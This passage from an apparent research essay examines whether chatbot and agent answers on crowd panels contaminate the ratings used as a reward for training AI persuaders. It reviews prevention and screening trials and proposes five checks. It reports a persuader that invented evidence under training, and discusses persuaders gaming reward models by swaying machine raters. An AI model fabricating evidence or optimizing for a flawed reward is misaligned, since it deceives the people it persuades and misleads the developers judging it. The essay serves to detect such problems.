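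Bonuses for human persuaders can have the same weakness. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes paying persuaders $1 for every 20 points of change in the assigned direction, up to $5. If a chatbot supplied a partner's final rating, and the rating moved 40 points in the assigned direction regardless of the argument, the persuader would earn $2. If it moved 40 points the other way, the persuader would presumably lose nothing, so erratic ratings would raise the average bonus without any persuasion.

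**The same things may persuade people and machines.** If so, the machine ratings reward what the developer wanted anyway. I find this the most convincing objection for the early stages of training, because a weak persuader can improve a great deal by learning what works on both audiences, such as longer replies and links to sources.

The objection becomes weaker as the persuader improves, because a system that already writes long, well-sourced replies has only finer features left to learn, and those are where people and models differ. The commercial models in the 2025 study may already have reached that point, since the reward model improved them so little. Choosing other topics would probably not help, because Chen and colleagues found that the kind of claim under debate had no measurable effect on how much people and models differed.

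Other work shows that success can depend on the audience. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 persuaded people in ways that had failed with a simple program designed to choose rationally. One explanation the paper offers is that people were more cooperative in conversation. The program was not a chatbot, so this is only indirect evidence about machine respondents on a panel.

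**Noise in the ratings may hide what influences automated respondents.** People's ratings change for many reasons unrelated to the conversation, so the changes are hard to predict from a transcript. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) trained three reward predictors for conversations about giving to charity. The predictors for the amount donated and for changes of mind did better than chance, but the predictor for agreeing to donate did not. If a reward model can barely detect what persuades people, who supply nearly all the data, it is unlikely to detect what changes the ratings of a few automated respondents.

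This objection is strong for small datasets and weaker for large ones, because more data averages out noise but not consistent bias. Experiments with simulated listeners can also reduce noise by running the same scenario several times and comparing the outcomes, as Liu and colleagues did with four conversations per scenario. Researchers can't restart a person's conversation from the same state of mind, so a panel-trained system needs many more participants to detect the same difference.

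Some errors cancel when a reward model chooses between candidate replies at one point in a conversation, because the respondent and the policy are the same for every candidate. A chatbot's tendency to rate that policy highly raises all the predicted scores equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. It can matter when developers select among whole conversations about different policies, because policies that chatbots rate highly will produce more apparent successes.

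**Training may leave the system little freedom.** The 2025 reward model could only pick among replies that another model had written. It could favour the reply most likely to influence an automated respondent, but it couldn't develop new ways of influencing one. *PersuaRL* (2026), which describes a system for conversations about insurance, asks whether reinforcement learning improves persuasion or merely optimizes reward models. The system uses reinforcement learning only to decide which specialised components contribute to a reply, and the part that writes the reply learns from model answers instead of from the reward. The paper reports that scores from human evaluators also improved, which is useful evidence that the system did more than optimize its reward models.

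Full reinforcement learning removes this protection, because the reward changes how the system writes. In the Old Bailey experiments, the system routinely invented evidence after only 100 training steps. Wei and colleagues then subtracted points for each dishonest or coercive tactic. This cut the use of such tactics by more than half, but the system was less persuasive than one trained on belief change alone. Such a penalty works only for faults the developers have thought to list, so it would not cover a harmless-looking style that happens to appeal to chatbots.

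## Trials of prevention and screening, and checks for a persuasion reward

Developers who use panel ratings as the reward for training a persuasive system can try to keep machine answers out of the data or test afterwards what the system learned. Most trials of ways to keep machine answers out have measured the effect on written answers.

### Requests and obstacles

For *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly divided 720 Prolific workers among nine versions of their summarising task. Workers received either no request about AI, an indirect request to use their own words, or a direct request not to use a language model. They also faced either no obstacle, a source text shown as an image, or a page that disabled copying and pasting. The classifier estimated these rates of chatbot use:

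| Request | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut the rate by a little over 40%, but nearly one summary in six still came from a chatbot. Each condition had only about 80 workers, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Across all conditions, the direct request and both obstacles significantly reduced use, while the indirect request did not.

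The direct request without an obstacle may have changed what workers admitted more than what they did. Admitted use fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. I don't put much weight on this because admissions followed no clear pattern in the other conditions, but it is a reason not to judge a ban by self-reports.

Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* cites the same experiment as evidence that clear instructions reduce AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%. Those figures come from the strictest measure, the rules about implausible speed and stray pasted text. The direct request reduced AI use by 35% on that measure, but by only 13% when the classifier was used to measure it. Prolific sells access to these workers, so it benefits from reporting the lower starting rate and the larger reduction.

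Workers who admitted using a chatbot finished 21.9% faster than the others overall, according to the published version of the study, but they were not significantly faster when they faced an obstacle. Obstacles may therefore deter chatbot use by removing the time it saves. However, disabling paste removes one of the clearest signs of chatbot use, and the direct request made honest work slightly worse. Summaries written after the request contained 5.8% fewer of the source's essential keywords, even among those classified as human-written. The researchers suspect that workers became wary of borrowing phrases from the text.

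Xu and Malkin tried similar measures in July and August 2025 with 250 people, using a survey about drones and privacy. They identified suspected chatbot users from self-reports and from repeated copying and pasting.

| Platform | Version of the survey | Respondents | Suspected chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Five minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | Ten minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
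| MTurk | Five minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| MTurk | Five minutes, copying and pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5% |

The request appeared on its own page, which explained that the researchers needed real people's opinions and asked respondents to agree not to use AI. None of the 50 people who saw it were suspected of using AI, but 8% of 50 is only four people, so the difference from the basic version was not statistically significant. Zero cases in 50 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. The longer survey had no more suspected use than the shorter one, but five extra minutes is a weak test of whether tedium leads people to use chatbots.

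The large fall on MTurk is hard to interpret because the two percentages come from different methods. With copying and pasting disabled, the researchers lost their main evidence of chatbot use and judged each response individually. Another 29.4% of the answers in that group were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Disabling copying and pasting may have turned some chatbot users into careless respondents, who are no better for a persuasion study. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copying and pasting enabled and recording it.

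In February 2026 they also ran three commercial browser agents through the survey with several sets of instructions. Together, the agents completed the basic version in 38 of 90 runs. When the survey asked respondents not to use AI, the agents completed it in 7 of 90, and all seven times the agent chose the option stating that it could not promise to avoid AI. Disabling copying and pasting reduced completions to 18 of 90. The result for the request not to use AI is the best evidence that simply asking can keep some machine ratings out, since an agent that refuses the survey gives no ratings. But it applies only to ordinary commercial agents with short instructions.

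Researchers already often rely on requests. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mainly in language technology. Of the 44 who had noticed chatbot answers in their own crowdsourced data, 31 had taken precautions, and about two-thirds of those had used warnings. The team notes that a warning can also give participants the idea of using a chatbot. Pay might also affect chatbot use. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a registered trial with 24 conditions and about 4,000 planned participants, varies the base payment among other things.

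### Screening and the people it removes

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested three ways of removing bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully and just want to collect rewards. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes the survey of 11,114 Americans in November 2024, before browser agents were widely available. Only about 1% of the written answers looked AI-written, although subtler AI answers may have gone unnoticed. The study is therefore evidence about bad respondents in general, most of whom were probably people or scripted bots.

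The trap questions were about things that almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station or using an invented social network called Fizzypress. The prescreening used Sentry, a CloudResearch product that asks a few questions before a survey and checks the respondent's device and location. CloudResearch also supplied the sample. For the third method, Pew asked respondents for their name and address and looked for them in a commercial list of registered voters.

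| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | None | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average effect of answer order, in points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Harris's lead over Trump, in points | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

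Almost nobody could truthfully answer "yes" to ten of those questions. The order effect is the extra support an answer gets when it is listed first, and it should be near zero among people who are paying attention. Trap questions and prescreening improved both measures. Voter-file matching made them worse, mainly because about half the sample declined to give their details, and those who declined were better respondents than those who agreed. Among those who declined, 3% said "yes" at least ten times, compared with 12% of those who gave a name and address.

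All three methods made the election estimate less accurate. Trump had beaten Harris by about 2 points, and the unscreened survey showed a tie. Mercer explains that the sample contained too many Harris voters, but bogus respondents tended to claim they had voted for the winner, so the two errors largely cancelled out. Removing bad answers can therefore expose a different problem with the sample, and a researcher who judged the screening by its effect on the election estimate would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

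Screening also reduces precision. Prescreening removed far more people than trap questions did for roughly the same improvement, so many of the additional people it removed may have been genuine respondents. If removed respondents aren't replaced, losing 48% of a sample widens the margin of error by about 39%, compared with 10% for losing 18%.

Wrongful exclusions can also change the estimated treatment effect. In Gordon's test for Prolific, a set of visual illusions caught every AI agent but also flagged 29% of the people. If 1% of a sample of 1,000 respondents were agents, excluding everyone flagged would remove 10 agents and about 287 people. If a message moved people by 9 points on average, but the wrongly excluded people by only 8, the average among the remaining people would be 9.4. That error of 0.4 points is larger than the 0.25-point bias the agents would have caused, based on the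 values from Westwood's strike experiment.

Researchers often exclude participants on weaker evidence than this. The 44 researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues most often cited an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion as signs of chatbot use. More than half had excluded suspect answers, and 39% had rejected the submissions. But Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it gives little support for using a speed cutoff to detect chatbot use.

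Celebi and colleagues recommend recruiting in two stages, with screening done in a baseline study before the main one. The main advantage for a persuasion experiment is that all exclusions happen before anyone sees a message, so they cannot make the treatment and control groups differ. The baseline study also gives researchers more evidence for screening respondents than a few trap questions would.

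However, a single baseline study would miss most workers who use a chatbot occasionally, since even the heaviest users in the chat logs consulted ChatGPT on only about one submission in eighteen. AI agents can also produce data that looks excellent, so researchers would invite them back if the first stage rewarded only attention and consistency. The people who pass are probably also more careful readers than the public, and a persuader trained on them might learn to make arguments that suit careful readers.

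### Safeguards that reach an attitude rating

Persuasion studies depend on ratings, but the prevention trials measured chatbot use in written answers. Xu and Malkin say they don't know whether their suspected chatbot users also got help with multiple-choice questions. Some evidence suggests that many did not, since only 67.4% of them passed a multiple-choice comprehension check that every chatbot the researchers tried answered correctly. Of the other respondents, 90.9% passed. The suspected users also differed significantly from the other respondents on six of nine opinion questions, which could reflect either a chatbot's answers or random clicking.

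| Safeguard | Written answers | Rating that a worker takes from a chatbot | Rating that an agent enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request not to use AI | Reduced use, though not significantly in every trial | Applies, but the trials did not measure it | Stopped most commercial agents in one test |
| Copying and pasting disabled | Reduced use | Probably little effect | Stopped one commercial agent but not another |
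| Prolific's check for chatbot use | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Prolific's check for agents | Covers only those an agent writes | Not covered | Covered, according to Prolific |
| Trap questions, prescreening or a baseline study | Remove the whole respondent | Removed only if the worker fails the screen | Removed only if the agent fails the screen |
| Identity checks and voter-file matching | Confirm a name | Do not show who chose the rating | Do not show who chose the rating |

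The biggest gap is in detecting a real person who reads a number in a chat window and moves the slider to match. Neither of Prolific's two checks is designed for this. Prolific says its check for agents covers every type of question, but its check for chatbot use covers only free-text questions, where it looks for signs such as pasting and tab-switching. From its own tests, the company claims 100% accuracy for the agent check and 98.7% precision for the chatbot check. It also tells researchers not to use the agent check in studies where participants need accessibility tools, so relying on that check could exclude disabled people.

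Obstacles to copying also work poorly for ratings. They deter people from writing with a chatbot by slowing them down, but a rating item is short and its answer doesn't need to be pasted. Prolific advises researchers to ask about specific personal experience, and gives "What is your view on social media?" as an example of a question that a chatbot answers easily. Attitude items are almost always questions of that kind. A researcher can add a question about something the persuader said, but the answer does not establish whether the participant or a chatbot chose the rating.

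Rilla and colleagues quote Prolific's promise to researchers of "100% human, ID-checked participants". For ratings, the "100% human" part of that promise depends largely on workers' honesty.

### Five ways to examine a trained persuader

Since no safeguard removes every machine rating, developers also need to check what a persuader has learned from a reward based on ratings. A persuader may have a large effect on language models even before training, so the useful comparison is between the trained persuader and its untrained version, with respondents randomly assigned to one or the other. The trained version's extra effect is its gain. If the persuader has learned to sway models, its gain should be much larger among machines than among people. The table separates what researchers have tried from what is proposed here.

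| Check | Already tried | Proposed here |
|---|---|---|
| Give known models the same survey | Westwood ran an agent through two experiments; Xu and Malkin ran agents through a survey with no treatment | Let known models talk to both versions of the persuader |
| Compare flagged and unflagged respondents | Mercer compared an answer-order effect before and after screening | Compare the gain in the two groups |
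| Test people in person | Zhang, Walatka and colleagues gave verified people a set of detection tests | Have people meet both versions under supervision |
| Follow up later | Hackenburg and colleagues did so after months, with AI that no reward model had trained | Follow up people who met either version |
| Measure something costly | Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations, with similar AI | Compare both versions on such an outcome |

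**Known models** are the cheapest respondents to test. Developers would have several chatbots and agents complete the survey in the ways that workers might use them. Some would hold the whole conversation in character, and others would receive only the transcript and the rating question. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 100 completed surveys for each version of the persuader would be enough to detect a gain of 10 points. A gain that keeps growing among models after it has levelled off among people would suggest that the persuader is learning to shift models' ratings.

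A large gain among models might also mean that models react more strongly than people do to the same things that persuade people. To tell these explanations apart, developers could train another persuader only on ratings from people they had supervised. If its gain among models were just as large, contaminated ratings would not be needed to explain the gain. The main weakness of the test is that nobody knows exactly which models and prompts panel workers use, so the models in the test might react differently from the ones in the data.

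The result would also show how much machine answers could have added to the score. If 1% of the answers came from machines, a 20-point gain among known models would add only 0.2 points.

**Flagged and unflagged respondents** can show very different effects in a randomised comparison. One of Mercer's questions asked whether undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay in the United States, with the two answers shown in random order. Removing the 18% of respondents who failed the trap questions cut the order effect from 9 points to 4, so a minority of bad respondents had more than doubled it. This implies an effect of about 30 points among those removed, though the estimate is rough because Pew weighted the two samples separately.

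A persuader's gain would be suspect if it appeared mostly among flagged respondents and shrank towards zero among the rest. But flagged groups also include careless people, who may agree with whatever they have just read, and honest people with an unusual writing style. Similar gains in both groups would not be very reassuring either, because the flags mostly miss workers who take only a rating from a chatbot. Researchers would also need large samples. If 5% of 10,000 respondents were flagged and split evenly between two versions of the persuader, the comparison could reliably detect only a gain of about 6 points or more among flagged respondents. The flags should come from tests completed before the conversation, so that the persuader cannot influence who is flagged.

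**Supervised participants** provide the most direct evidence about the trained persuader's gain among humans. If it beat the untrained one on the panel but not in person, where researchers could see who was answering, machine ratings would be a serious possible explanation. But laboratory participants are often students, and they may concentrate harder or feel watched. Researchers could reduce this problem by recruiting panel members who live nearby and randomly assigning them to take part at home or in person.

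The number of people needed limits this check to large gains. Assuming that a first rating correlates at 0.8 with the second, detecting the 2.32-point gain that the 2025 reward model gave the open Llama persuaders would take about 660 people for each version. Detecting the commercial models' gain of 0.63 points would take about 8,900 for each, which is hardly practical in a laboratory. If a small supervised study found no gain, that would therefore be weak evidence about whether a modest gain on the panel was real.

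**A later rating** separates lasting changes in attitude from ratings that a person or chatbot merely entered on the day. Automated responses would be suspected if a trained persuader's extra effect vanished within weeks while the effect it shares with an untrained persuader lasted. Real people could also produce this pattern, because training on immediate ratings could favour tactics that win only brief agreement. An agent that stored its earlier answers could defeat the check by repeating them, and workers who use chatbots may be more or less likely to return than others.

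Waiting too long would make the test useless. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If a gain of 2.32 points faded at the same rate, only about 0.34 points would be left, and detecting that would take at least 30,000 people for each version. A follow-up after a few weeks has a better chance of finding a difference, if enough of the effect survives.

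**When a decision costs them money**, workers are less likely to leave it to a chatbot. Researchers could extend the 2026 donation test to a persuader trained on panel ratings by letting respondents give part of a bonus to a group campaigning for the policy under discussion. If training increased the persuader's effect on ratings but not on donations, it might have learned to persuade the chatbots answering the survey. It might equally have learned to change what people say without changing what they will pay for, which would be a flaw in the reward even if no chatbots were answering. Donations would also depend on what people think of the group, so the researchers would need to choose one that most supporters of the policy would be willing to fund.
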